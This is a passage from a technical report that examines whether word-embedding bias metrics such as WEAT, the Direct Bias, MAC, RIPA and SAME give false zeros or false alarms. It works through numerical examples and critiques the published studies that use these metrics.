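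Schröder and colleagues found a reversal of this sort in DistilBERT. Using 25 attribute words per gender, they computed the individual biases of job titles in two selections of stereotypically male and female jobs. The male and female jobs were clearly distinct in the smaller selection but not quite separable in the larger one. Most people would say the smaller selection showed the more obvious bias, but its effect size was lower. This example covers one model and two selections of words, so it shows that the reversal can happen in a real embedding but not how often it does.

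They also tested GPT, the early OpenAI model, where the male and female job titles had similar biases and d was low. From the comparison between the two models, they suggest that large differences in effect size can still reveal real differences in bias. That seems reasonable for the stereotype being tested. But d can't show whether the jobs lean male or female overall, because it would have been just as low in GPT if every job had shifted toward male by the same amount.

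### More than two groups, or a single word

WEAT handles two protected groups at a time. The paper *What are the biases in my word embedding?* generalizes its test statistic to any number of groups, n, by pairing each attribute set with a set of targets that supposedly go with it. With x̄ᵢ and āᵢ for the average vectors of the i-th target set and attribute set, and x̄ and ā for the averages of these over all the groups, the formula is:

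g = Σ (x̄ᵢ − x̄) · (āᵢ − ā)

Schröder and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the original authors meant to scale the vectors to length 1 first, and they do so to match WEAT. Multiplying out the brackets then shows that g is the sum of each target set's association with its own group, minus the sum of every target set's associations with every group divided by n. With two groups, g is half the gap D, so the four jobs score 0.3 when "engineer" is with "pilot" and 0 when it is with "secretary".

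Since g does not divide by a standard deviation, it is always defined, and it is zero whenever every target is equidistant. This is an improvement on d, but g can also be zero when every word is biased. Suppose every word in three target sets has associations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 with three religions. Each word is closest to the first religion, but g = (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) − 3.6/3 = 0.

Biases for different groups can also cancel. Suppose all nine associations are 0.4, except that the first target set's association with its own religion is 0.5 and the second's is 0.3. A stereotype then holds for the first religion and is reversed for the second, but g is again zero. Without the division, g also can't be compared between models, because its maximum depends on how far apart the attribute vectors are.

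For single words, Caliskan-Islam and her coauthors introduced a variant called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It divides a word's individual bias by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the attribute words:

(mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all words x in A and B)

With only one target, there are no other targets to cancel its bias. When this score is defined, it is zero if and only if the word has the same association with both groups, as the equidistance condition requires. But the score is undefined if the word has exactly the same cosine with every attribute word, even though that is the most neutral case. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with only "he" and "she" as attributes, the word at (1, 1) has no score. A word with cosines of 0.601 and 0.600 would get the same extreme score as one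 with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, either 2 or −2 depending on which pronoun comes first.

Averaging the scores of many words would bring back the same problem, but WEFAT instead uses a regression to test whether the scores predict a known fact about each word. The scores of occupations correlated with women's share of each occupation, and the scores of certain androgynous names, such as Kelly and Tracy, had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of women among people with those names. A correlation depends on how the scores and the facts vary together, so adding a constant to every score would not change it. These results therefore do not depend on whether a score of zero means no bias.

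### When zero is the right answer

WEAT's defenders can reply that a test should be judged by the comparison it is used to make. Suppose someone wants to know whether engineers and secretaries, who mostly work in offices, are more male-associated than pilots and nurses, who often work shifts. In the invented model they are not, so the score of zero is correct. The tester goes wrong only by reading it as "these words have no gender bias". Schröder and colleagues accept a version of this defense, acknowledging that WEAT may have an advantage for testing a specific hypothesis.

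Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who introduced WEAT, used it in this way. They took every word list from earlier psychological studies. They began with uncontroversial associations and found effect sizes of 1.50 for flowers as more pleasant than insects, and 1.53 for musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons. They argued that the associations in the embedding match those in people, and stressed that this did not depend on the distances themselves having any meaning. The words in each set came from a prior hypothesis, so there was little room to contrive a result like the one about the door and the curtain.

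A negative score means that the association runs opposite to the hypothesis. *Global Voices, Local Biases* explains that a negative effect size with a one-sided p-value above 0.95 indicates a significant association in the reverse direction, and that swapping the target sets would make the effect size positive.

*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) describes the p-value as a guard against large effect sizes that arise by chance. This matters most for short lists. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large effect size does not guarantee greater significance, as the four jobs show. Grouping "engineer" with "pilot" gives the maximum d, but one in six of the possible divisions gives a d that large, so even this result could easily be luck. With eight words in each set, the maximum would occur in one division in 12,870.

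These figures count ties, including the original grouping itself. The text of the 2016 draft describes the p-value as the probability of a difference at least as great as the one observed, but its formula counts only strictly greater differences. This hardly matters for long lists, but for very short ones it can decide whether a result is significant. "Door" and "curtain" allow only two divisions, the original and its reverse. Ethayarajh and colleagues follow the formula and get p = 0 for both of their contradictory results, which they describe as highly significant. Their objection to the effect size still holds, but a tester who computed the p-value correctly, by counting ties, would have got 0.5 and seen that neither result was significant.

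*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) warns that the effect size can make a modest gap look large because it divides by the spread of the individual word biases. Each of these biases is already an average over several attribute words, and averages vary less than the raw cosines. In one example with a seemingly large effect size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in means ran from only 0.0052 to 0.061. The paper then simulates similarities with the same true mean for both groups and a realistic spread. In about 38% of 10,000 runs, the score was at least as extreme as the one in the example by chance. This is a good reason to look at the raw cosines as well, particularly when generalizing beyond the words on the list.

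Schröder and colleagues sensibly recommend always reporting the p-value together with d, but a p-value does not make a zero trustworthy. The p-value depends only on how the original gap ranks among the gaps for other divisions of the same words. Adding a constant to every bias, or multiplying every bias by the same positive number, does not change this ranking. A lean toward male that all the words share therefore affects neither the p-value nor d. The p-value also cannot distinguish large biases from negligible ones. If eight jobs had a bias of 0.0001 and eight had −0.0001, d would be 2 and the p-value 1 in 12,870, exactly as if the biases were 0.3 and −0.3. When d is zero because opposite biases cancel, a high p-value means only that many other divisions of the words give a gap at least as large.

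If WEAT is good at testing particular stereotypes, it should agree with other tests of the same stereotypes. Schröder and colleagues compared it with CrowS-Pairs, which uses paired sentences to test whether a language model assigns a higher likelihood to a stereotypical statement than to the same statement about another group. They took models with unusually high or low bias on CrowS-Pairs and checked whether WEAT scores showed which of two models was more biased. WEAT was right every time for gender, which they suggest is because both tests look for exactly the same stereotypes, but wrong every time for age. Across all 26 models, they found no statistically significant correlation between WEAT and CrowS-Pairs scores, so the perfect result for gender is weak evidence that WEAT is good at testing particular stereotypes.

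## Do the Direct Bias, MAC and other metrics pass the test?

The WEAT effect size fails the equidistance condition because it lets opposite biases cancel and then divides by their spread. The Direct Bias, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in 2016, does neither of these things, but it can still give a false zero. It measures how far each neutral word lies along a single "gender direction" g in the vector space, ignores the sign, and averages the results:

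DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The sum runs over the words w in N, a list of |N| words that should be neutral. The exponent c controls how much small overlaps with g count. With c = 1, the score is the average absolute cosine. The score is 0 if every word is at right angles to g and 1 if every word points along g, in either direction.

The simplest choice of g is the difference between two words, such as "she" and "he". The invented vectors for these words, scaled to length 1, are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so g points along (−0.2, 0.2). "Nurse" lies on the vertical axis and "engineer" on the horizontal, and each has an absolute cosine of about 0.71 with g. The Direct Bias of the two jobs is therefore about 0.71, although their individual biases of 0.2 and −0.2 average to zero.

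With a single pair, the Direct Bias meets the equidistance condition for any c above 0. When "she" and "he" have length 1, a word's cosine with their difference equals its individual bias divided by the distance between the two pronouns. This cosine is zero exactly when the word is equally similar to both. The Direct Bias averages absolute values, which cannot cancel, so a score of zero means every word is equidistant. This is no longer guaranteed when the bias direction g comes from several pairs.

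### How several pairs become one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues used more than one pair because individual words can have meanings unrelated to gender, as "man" does in "oh man" and "man the station". To see how well different pairs capture gender, they asked online workers for words that are male or female by definition, then checked whether each word was closer to the matching member of a pair. "She" and "he" classified 92% of the words correctly, compared with 75% for "Mary" and "John".

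To combine the pairs, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of points varies most. For gender, it works as follows:

1. For each pair, find the midpoint between the two vectors and subtract it from both. This leaves two opposite vectors, each half as long as the difference between the words.
2. Collect these vectors, x₁, x₂ and so on, from all the pairs.
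3. Find the vector v of length 1 that makes the sum of squares Σ (v · xᵢ)² as large as possible. This is the first principal component, and it serves as g.

If all the pairs differed in the same way, their differences would be parallel and g would be their common direction. Real differences are not parallel, but in the Google News embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, one direction accounted for most of the variation among ten pairs. Ten random vectors had no dominant direction. A single gender direction was therefore a reasonable summary of that embedding.

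The Direct Bias of 327 occupations in the same embedding was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues took to confirm that many occupations have a substantial gender component. That number is hard to judge by itself. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, so a list of words unrelated to gender could easily score about half as much. The embedding is clearly biased, though, since the occupations' positions between "he" and "she" had a rank correlation of 0.51 with how stereotypical the online workers thought them.

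### A word that leans the same way on both pairs but scores zero

Schröder and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that the Direct Bias is not trustworthy, using two pairs of words in a plane. One version of their example has these vectors:

- group A: a₁ = (−1, 2) and a₂ = (−1, −2)
- group C: c₁ = (1, −2) and c₂ = (1, 2)

The pairs are a₁ with c₁ and a₂ with c₂. The two vectors in each pair are exact opposites, so both midpoints are at the origin and subtracting them changes nothing. The squared coordinates sum to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 along the horizontal axis and 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 along the vertical axis. No direction gives a sum larger than 16, so g is (0, 1).

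But the groups differ horizontally, with both words of group A on the left and both words of group C on the right. Each group has one high word and one low word, and PCA has picked up this vertical variation because it is larger.

A target at (1, 0) has a cosine of −0.447 with both words of group A and 0.447 with both words of group C. It leans toward group C on both pairs, and the difference of 0.894 between its associations with the two groups is the largest that any target could have with these attribute words. Yet its Direct Bias is 0, because it is at right angles to g. This false zero is enough to disqualify the metric.

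The other half of the proof is more contestable. A target at (0, 1) has cosines of 0.894 and −0.894 with the words of group A, and −0.894 and 0.894 with those of group C. Its average association with each group is therefore zero, but its Direct Bias is 1, the maximum. Schröder and colleagues count this as a false alarm, which is correct under their condition. They also describe the target as equidistant from the two words in each pair, which is wrong, because it is much closer to a₁ than to c₁ and to c₂ than to a₂. It resembles a word that is far closer to "he" than to "she" but also far closer to "mother" than to "father". Such a word is neutral on average, but not by the standard of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who wanted neutral words to be equidistant from the two words in each pair.

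If all the attribute vectors have the same length, this objection applies to every false alarm of the Direct Bias. A word that is equidistant within every pair is at right angles to the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The first principal component, g, is a weighted sum of those differences, so the word is also at right angles to g and scores 0. A word can therefore cause a false alarm only if it is closer to one group's attribute in some pairs and to the other group's in others.

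A Direct Bias of 0 guarantees equal average associations only if g lies along the same line as â − ĉ, the difference between the average vectors of the two groups after scaling each attribute word to length 1. This is because a word scores 0 when it is at right angles to g, but has equal average associations when it is at right angles to â − ĉ. If the angle between the two lines is φ, a word with a Direct Bias of 0 can have an individual bias as high as sin φ times the maximum, which is 17% of the maximum for an angle of 10° and 50% for 30°. In the example above, the angle is 90°, so a word that scores 0 can have the maximum bias. A tester can easily compute this angle before relying on the score. Using â − ĉ itself as the direction also avoids the problem, and SAME, a later metric from the same research group, does this for two groups.

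### Two pairs out of 25

Schröder and colleagues looked for this problem in BERT, using the differences between the words in 25 gendered pairs. The differences had very low correlations with one another, so there was no obvious common gender direction. The first principal component mostly reflected just two pairs, which differed a lot from the others. When they left those two out, the new component represented the remaining 23 better.

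A few pairs can dominate because PCA weights each difference by its squared length, so a difference three times as long as the others counts nine times as much. Pairs whose differences are no longer than the rest can also dominate if they point in the same direction. Suppose 23 differences of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, and two more of length 1 share a direction at right angles to all 23. The sum of squared projections is 2 along the shared direction but at most 1 along any direction made up of the other 23, so those two alone determine g.

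The experiment shows that g can be a poor summary of the chosen words in a widely used model. It covers one model and one list of pairs, and Schröder and colleagues don't report how much the scores of particular job titles changed. They sensibly recommend checking how well g correlates with the individual pairs before using g.

They also suggest replacing the single direction with several principal components, as Bolukbasi and colleagues allowed in their debiasing method. A word's bias is then the length of its projection onto the space the components span, after its vector is scaled to length 1. In the counterexample, two components cover the whole plane, so the target at (1, 0) scores 1 instead of 0. More generally, if the components cover every difference between partners, a score of 0 means that the word is equidistant from the two partners in each pair.

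The drawback is that almost any vector will overlap somewhat with so many directions. BERT's standard version uses vectors of 768 numbers, and a random vector of that size would typically score about 0.18 against 25 components. *The SAME Score*, by Schröder and colleagues, uses one component fewer than the number of groups, so with two genders there is again only a single direction.

That paper also tests whether the Direct Bias can identify the more biased of two models, judging bias by how the models behave in later tasks. For gender, it was right in 51% of comparisons on short biographies and 57% on online comments, barely better than chance. It was wrong every time on CrowS-Pairs, but CrowS-Pairs measures whether models favor stereotypes over their opposites, which the Direct Bias does not measure. WEAT did no better on the biographies and comments, at 51% and 53%, so a badly chosen direction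 is probably not the main reason for the Direct Bias's poor results there. Schröder and colleagues point out that a finished system can also pick up bias from the data for its task.

### MAC averages where it should compare

WEAT and the original Direct Bias were designed for two groups, but race and religion usually involve more. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, therefore introduced a metric called MAC, for "mean average cosine similarity". The name is misleading, because MAC averages cosine distances, which are 1 minus the cosine similarity. For a target t and an attribute set Aⱼ, the average distance is 1 − s(t, Aⱼ). MAC is the average of these distances over all targets and all attribute sets:

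MAC = 1 − (average of s(t, Aⱼ) over all t and j)

It ranges from 0 to 2, and Manzini and colleagues treat a move toward 1 as a reduction in bias.

They use group-related words, such as "church, synagogue, mosque", as targets and words that should not be associated with any of them, such as "violent, liberal, conservative", as attributes. The 2021 draft by Schröder and colleagues swaps these roles, using neutral words as targets and group words as attributes. A cosine is the same in either order, so the swap does not change the average if the sets within each role are equal in size.

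With one target and two groups, A and B, the formula becomes:

MAC = 1 − (s(t, A) + s(t, B)) / 2

Individual bias is the difference between the two associations, but MAC depends only on their sum. Two numbers with the same sum can differ by any amount, so MAC contains almost no information about whether the associations are equal.

Two arrangements show that MAC fails both halves of the condition. In the first, "he" and "she" point in opposite directions and "secretary" is at an angle of 30° to "she". Its cosines are 0.866 with "she" and −0.866 with "he", so the distances are 0.134 and 1.866. Their average is 1, which is MAC's score for no bias, even though "secretary" is much closer to "she" than to "he". Every word scores 1 in this arrangement because its two cosines always cancel.

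In the other arrangement, "he" and "she" are 60° apart and "secretary" is midway between them, so its cosine with each pronoun is 0.866 and its distance from each is 0.134. MAC is therefore 0.134, far from its no-bias value. This is a false alarm, because "secretary" is equidistant from the two pronouns.

Pronouns in real embeddings don't point in opposite directions, but a false zero can still occur. A word with associations of 0.1 and −0.1 also has a MAC of 1, and such a word can exist even if the cosine between "he" and "she" is 0.9. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "nurse", with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, has a MAC of 0.3, while the equidistant word at (1, 1) has a MAC of about 0.01. Anyone who took a score closer to 1 as better would conclude that the neutral word was more biased than "nurse".

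This matters for debiasing, where researchers mostly use MAC. Suppose a word has associations of 0.5 and 0.3 with two groups, so its MAC is 0.6. One method changes the associations to 0.1 and −0.1, which raises MAC to a perfect 1 but leaves the difference between the groups at 0.2. Another method changes them to 0.4 and 0.4, which removes the difference but leaves MAC at 0.6. A researcher choosing by MAC would pick the first method, even though it left the difference unchanged.

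Manzini and colleagues tested their own debiasing methods on embeddings trained on about 56 million sentences from American Reddit users. "Hard" debiasing extends the neutralize-and-equalize method to more than two groups, while "soft" debiasing only reduces the bias component and is meant to preserve the other relationships between words.

| MAC for | Before | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
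|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All six changes are toward 1 and statistically significant, and Manzini and colleagues conclude that debiasing reduced bias. The changes show that the group words became less similar, on average, to the stereotype words. Bias may well have fallen too, but these averages could have changed in the same way even if every gap between the groups had stayed the same. The significance test can't rule this out, because it only tests whether the average distances changed.

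MAC also fails a different standard of neutrality that could be used to defend it, under which a word's cosine with every group should be 0. By this standard, an embedding that associates "violent" equally with all religions is still objectionable, and the result for "secretary" in the second arrangement is not a false alarm. The standard is reasonable for insults and slurs, but less so for job titles, which one would expect to have something in common with words for people. MAC fails it because cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 average to 0, even though both show an association. Averaging absolute cosines would fix this, since that average is 0 only if every cosine is.

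MAC also cannot show which group a stereotype attaches to. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* notes that one could equally well compute MAC by finding the average distance for each religion and then averaging the results. If the distances from a list of hostile adjectives are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 for three religions, MAC is 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if all three distances were 0.8, so the score does not show that one religion is much closer to the adjectives in the first case.

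*From Prejudice to Parity* (2024) nevertheless uses MAC as the primary metric for a new debiasing method. It reports that MAC increases for race, gender and religion, and concludes that the method reduces bias. It justifies the choice by describing MAC as an extension of WEAT to more than two groups. MAC does share WEAT's purpose, but it adds the groups' associations together, whereas WEAT subtracts one group's association from another's.

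### Relative norm distance

Schröder and colleagues did not test the remaining three metrics. The verdicts on them, like the one on MAC, are this report's own and come from applying the equidistance condition to each metric's definition.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used embeddings to study how stereotypes changed in the United States during the 20th century. Their metric, relative norm distance, compares ordinary straight-line distances instead of angles. They scale every word vector to length 1 and average the vectors for each group, which gives v₁ and v₂. The score for a list M of neutral words is:

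Σ (‖t − v₁‖ − ‖t − v₂‖), summed over the words t in M

A positive score means that the words are closer to the second group, and 0 is the no-bias value.

The terms in this sum keep their signs, so opposite biases cancel. With "she" as the first group and "he" as the second, "nurse" and "engineer" contribute equal and opposite amounts, so the score is 0 even though neither word is neutral. The metric can therefore give a list of biased words a score of 0.

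It can also fail for a single word. The squared distance between a word t and a group's average v is:

‖t − v‖² = 1 − 2 t · v + ‖v‖²

The product t · v is the word's association with the group. But the distance also depends on ‖v‖, the length of the group's average vector. If a group's words all point in nearly the same direction, their average has a length close to 1. If they are scattered, they partly cancel and the average is shorter. Setting the two distances equal shows that the score of a single word is zero when:

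s(t, A₁) − s(t, A₂) = (‖v₁‖² − ‖v₂‖²) / 2

The right-hand side is zero only if the averages are equally long. Suppose the squared lengths are 0.8 for the male words and 0.6 for the female words. A job with associations of 0.4 to male and 0.3 to female is then at a distance of 1 from both averages, so it scores 0 even though it leans male. A job with an association of 0.3 to both groups is at distances of about 1.095 and 1, so it appears to lean female even though it is equidistant under the condition. The metric thus shifts scores toward the group whose words are more scattered. With one word per group, both averages have length 1 and this problem disappears.

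Garg and colleagues compared their metric with a version that uses the difference between t · v₂ and t · v₁, and the two correlated at 0.973 to 0.999 in eight comparisons. For a single word, this alternative is the individual bias with the sign reversed, so it meets the condition. But a high correlation can't show that both versions give zero for the same words, because adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the correlation unchanged. A difference in the lengths of the averages has roughly that effect.

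The comparison with census data provides better evidence. In the Google News embedding, the line relating an occupation's gender score to the share of women in it passes through the origin, so occupations with about as many women as men have scores near 0. The same was approximately true for each decade from 1910 to 1990. If the lengths of the male and female averages had differed much, the line should have missed the origin, unless another error compensated. The zero for gender was therefore probably close to the right place in these embeddings.

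The sum also suits the historical question. The average score of the occupations leaned toward men throughout the century but moved closer to 0 between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women's share of the jobs grew. This is good evidence that the overall lean shrank, but it does not by itself show that stereotypes about particular jobs weakened, because some jobs could have moved further toward women while others stayed strongly male.

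To find the occupations most associated with each of three ethnic groups, Garg and colleagues subtracted a word's distance to one group from its average distance to the other two. This version can also give a score of zero when the three distances differ. For example, a word at distances of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 from the three groups scores 0 for the first group. Its scores for the other two are not zero, so a tester would need to check all three scores.

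### The embedding coherence test

Sunipa Dev and Jeff Phillips introduced the embedding coherence test in 2019, in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*. It checks whether professions rank in the same order by similarity to male words as by similarity to female words. *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) explains that a tester averages the vectors for each group, then ranks the professions by their cosine with each average. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. *VERB* (2021), a paper on a tool for visualizing debiasing methods, gives the usual interpretation, in which 1 means the same order and the least bias, and −1 means the opposite order and the most bias.

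If every profession has the same association with both groups, the two rankings are identical and the score is 1. The test therefore gives no false alarms, provided that the attribute vectors have length 1 and the professions are not all tied. If they are all tied, the correlation is undefined because there is no order to compare. If the attribute vectors have different lengths, the longer ones have more influence on the average, so even an equidistant list can score below 1.

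But identical rankings do not require equal associations. Suppose the cosines of three jobs are as follows:

| Job | With male words | With female words | Individual bias toward male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Engineer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cook | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The jobs are in the same order in both columns (pilot, engineer, cook), so the score is a perfect 1. But every job leans male, and the amounts differ, so the list has both a skew and a stereotype. Any list in which all the jobs lean male by the same amount would also score 1.

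The score can just as easily exaggerate small biases. If the three jobs had cosines of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 with male words and 0.499, 0.500 and 0.501 with female words, the rankings would be exactly reversed. The score would be −1, the worst possible, although no individual bias is larger than 0.002. Two of the jobs are slightly biased, so this is not a false alarm, but the score depends on the order of the cosines and not on their size.

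The test is a good guide when only the order of the similarities matters. If a program recommended the ten jobs most similar to each candidate's profile, a male and a female candidate with matching rankings would see the same ten jobs. The test would be a poor guide for a program that starts with a job and ranks the candidates, because that program compares similarities across the columns of the table and would rank the male candidate higher for all three jobs.

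*Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias mitigation* (2026) uses the same name for a different calculation, the rank correlation between similarities before and after debiasing instead of between two groups. A high score means that debiasing preserved the order of the similarities. This is a useful check that a method has not damaged the embedding, but a method that changed nothing would score 1, however biased the embedding was.

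### The relational inner product association

In their 2019 paper criticizing WEAT, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA) as an alternative. Like the Direct Bias, RIPA uses a direction g, the first principal component of the differences between paired words, scaled to length 1. But it scores a single word t by the inner product t · g, which keeps the sign and isn't divided by the length of t. Its no-bias value is 0.

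RIPA meets the equidistance condition when it uses one pair of attribute words whose vectors have equal length. The score is then proportional to the word's individual bias times the length of the word's vector, so it is zero exactly when the bias is zero.

Scores based on the difference between two attribute vectors can be wrong when the vectors have unequal lengths. Suppose "he" is at (4, 3), with length 5, and "she" is at (6, 8), with length 10. The direction from "he" to "she" is then (2, 5). A word at (5, −2) is at right angles to this direction, so it gets a false zero even though its cosine is 0.52 with "he" and 0.26 with "she". A word at (1, 1) causes a false alarm because it scores about 1.3 even though its cosine is 0.99 with both pronouns. Scaling all the attribute vectors to length 1 before taking their difference would prevent both errors.

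Whether these count as errors depends on how an application measures similarity. The word at (5, −2) has the same inner product, 14, with both pronouns, so a search program that ranked results by inner products would treat the pronouns equally. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* advises keeping vectors' original lengths rather than scaling them to 1, on the grounds that a vector's length carries information about how reliable it is. RIPA is consistent with that advice, but a RIPA of 0 does not establish that a word's cosines are equal.

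With several pairs, RIPA has the same problem as the Direct Bias. The two pairs in the counterexample above give the same vertical direction, so the target at (1, 0) again scores 0 even though it leans toward group C on both pairs. RIPA also keeps its signs, so averaging it over a list of words would let opposite biases cancel, which the Direct Bias prevents.

### The metrics compared

The table shows whether each metric, in its usual form, meets the condition. "False zero" covers any no-bias value, including 1 for MAC and the embedding coherence test.

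| Metric | No-bias value | False zeros? | False alarms? | Cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT effect size | 0 | Yes | Undefined for a perfectly neutral list | Opposite or shared biases cancel; division by the spread | Schröder and colleagues, 2024 |
| Direct Bias, one pair | 0 | No | No | None, if the paired vectors have equal length | Derived here |
| Direct Bias, several pairs | 0 | Yes | Yes, but only for words whose leans differ between pairs | The principal component can differ from the average difference between groups | Schröder and colleagues, 2024; limit on false alarms derived here |
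| MAC | 1 | Yes | Yes | Averages associations instead of comparing them | Derived here |
| Relative norm distance | 0 | Yes | Yes, if the group averages differ in length | Opposite biases cancel; distance depends on how scattered a group's words are | Derived here |
| Embedding coherence test | 1 | Yes | No, if attribute vectors have length 1; undefined if all targets tie | Compares only the order of the associations | Derived here |
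| RIPA, single word | 0 | Yes | Yes | Unequal vector lengths; with several pairs, also the principal component | Derived here |

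## Can a metric be built that meets the condition?

The individual bias of a single word already meets the equidistance condition. A metric for a whole list of words has to combine these biases without letting them cancel out. Schröder and colleagues showed that the largest possible individual bias varies from model to model, so the metric also has to put the biases on a common scale. In their 2021 draft, they had already proposed a metric that does both, called SAME ("Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings").

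### SAME for two groups

As before, let â and b̂ be the average vectors of groups A and B, with every attribute vector scaled to length 1. Dividing the individual bias by the distance between these averages leaves a plain cosine:

b(t) = s(t, A, B) / ‖â − b̂‖ = cos(t, â − b̂)

This scaled bias can range from −1 to 1 in any model. Schröder and colleagues take its absolute value for each of the m targets and average the results:

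SAME(T) = (|b(t₁)| + … + |b(tₘ)|) / m

Suppose again that "engineer" and "pilot" each have a bias of 0.3 toward male, and "secretary" and "nurse" each have a bias of −0.3. If the group averages are 0.6 apart, the scaled biases are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and SAME is 0.5. The WEAT effect size for these jobs was 0 or 2, depending on how the tester grouped them. SAME doesn't require the tester to group the jobs, because it uses a single list.

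SAME is an average of absolute values, so it is 0 only if every target's scaled bias is 0. A scaled bias is 0 exactly when the target's two associations are equal, so SAME is 0 if and only if every target is equidistant. Its maximum is 1, reached when every target points along the line between the group averages. This is possible wherever a model's group averages lie, so SAME is also magnitude-comparable.

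The formula is undefined when the two averages are equal, because it divides zero by zero. Schröder and colleagues assume this case doesn't occur. Software could safely return 0 here, since every word is then equidistant.

For one pair of attribute words whose vectors have equal length, SAME is the Direct Bias with c = 1. For several pairs, SAME uses the difference between the group averages instead of a principal component. In the counterexample to the Direct Bias, the two group averages lie to the left and right of the origin, so SAME measures along the horizontal axis. The target at (1, 0), which leaned toward group C on both pairs but had a Direct Bias of 0, has a SAME of 1. The target at (0, 1) has a SAME of 0, which is correct under the condition, although that target leans strongly in opposite directions on the two pairs.

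### More than two groups

With three or more groups, a neutral word's vector must be at right angles to every difference between group averages. In the first version of the draft, Schröder and colleagues chose one group as a reference and measured a word's overlap with the difference between that group and each of the others. They removed each overlap from the word's vector before measuring the next, then added up the sizes of the overlaps.

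This sum is zero only for an equidistant word, but its maximum depends on the model. For three groups, the maximum is √(1 + sin² φ), where φ is the angle between the two differences. It is close to 1 if the differences are nearly parallel and 1.41 if they are at right angles. The first version therefore lacked the magnitude-comparability claimed for it.

The revised draft fixes this. For groups with average vectors â₁, …, âₙ, the calculation is as follows:

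1. Take the differences â₂ − â₁, …, âₙ − â₁.
2. From each difference, subtract whatever overlaps with the earlier ones, and scale the remainder to length 1. This gives perpendicular vectors u₁, u₂ and so on. If nothing remains of a difference, leave it out.
3. Compute the cosine of the target with each of these vectors, and combine them:

SAME(t) = √(cos²(t, u₁) + cos²(t, u₂) + …)

The result is the length of the target's projection onto the space that the group differences span, after scaling the target to length 1. It lies between 0 and 1. The score for a list is the average over its targets.

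For example, a word could have associations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 with three religions. In the simple case where each religion has one attribute vector and the three vectors are at right angles, the word's cosine with u₁ is 0, because the word is equally close to the first two religions. Its cosine with u₂ is about −0.08, so SAME is about 0.08, which reflects the bias toward the first two religions.

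Schröder and colleagues skip a step in their proof that this score is trustworthy. They treat each cosine as the scaled bias between the reference group and one other group, but in general this is true only of the first cosine. If the same word's associations were, in order, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, its cosine with u₂ would be about 0.04, even though the word is equally close to the first and third religions. Changing the order of the groups can change the separate cosines but not the length of the projection.

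The conclusion still holds, and the missing step is short:

SAME(t) = 0
⇔ t is at right angles to every uᵢ
⇔ t is at right angles to every difference âᵢ − â₁
⇔ s(t, Aᵢ) = s(t, A₁) for every i

The second and third lines are equivalent because each uᵢ is a weighted sum of the differences, and each difference is a weighted sum of the uᵢ. The last line follows because a target's association with a group is the dot product of its scaled vector and that group's average. If every association equals the first, they are all equal.

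However, scores for different numbers of groups are not comparable, because more groups span a larger space, which captures more of any vector. A random 768-dimensional vector, the size BERT uses, has an average SAME of about 0.029 with two groups and 0.045 with three. A model could therefore score higher for religion than for gender without being more biased about religion.

### Separate scores for skew and stereotype

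SAME measures the size of the biases but not their direction. If all four jobs leaned male by 0.3, SAME would still be 0.5. Schröder and colleagues add two more scores. The skew score is the average of the scaled biases, keeping their signs. They describe the stereotype score as the standard deviation of the scaled biases. The original four jobs have a skew of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If all four leaned male by 0.3, the skew would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.

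The formula printed for the stereotype score is not quite a standard deviation:

(1/m) √(Σ (b(t) − skew)²)

In a standard deviation, the 1/m belongs inside the square root. Placing it outside makes the result too small by a factor of √m, so the original four jobs would score 0.25 instead of 0.5. The error grows with the length of the list, so entering every word twice would lower the score by 29%. The misplaced 1/m is probably a notation mistake, because the proof that the score lies between 0 and 1 uses the ordinary standard deviation.

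Neither score meets the equidistance condition by itself, since each is 0 for one of the two biased lists above. The draft proves both failures and also proves that a trustworthy metric must react to both skew and stereotype. Yet its summary table marks both scores as trustworthy, which contradicts these theorems. In the first version of the draft, which was clearer on this point, Schröder and colleagues wrote that neither score is trustworthy but that one could use the two jointly.

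Together they do meet the condition, by a standard identity:

average of b(t)² = skew² + (standard deviation)²

If the skew and the standard deviation are both zero, the average squared bias is zero, so every scaled bias is zero. Both are also zero whenever every scaled bias is zero. The square root of the average squared bias would also work as a single trustworthy score. It is 0.5 for both sets of four jobs, but in general it gives large biases more weight than SAME does.

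For more than two groups, the draft suggests computing skew and stereotype for every pair of groups, or for each group against all the others combined. Either would establish equidistance, as long as the tester reports every comparison, not just the largest.

### 330 models with known biases

The equidistance condition determines what a score of zero means, but not whether higher scores go with more bias. To test whether they do, Schröder and colleagues created models with known biases. They assigned each of 258 gender-neutral occupations a probability of appearing with a male pronoun, then used those probabilities to fill in about 30 template sentences, such as one about a worker enjoying his or her lunch. They then fine-tuned BERT to predict the pronouns.

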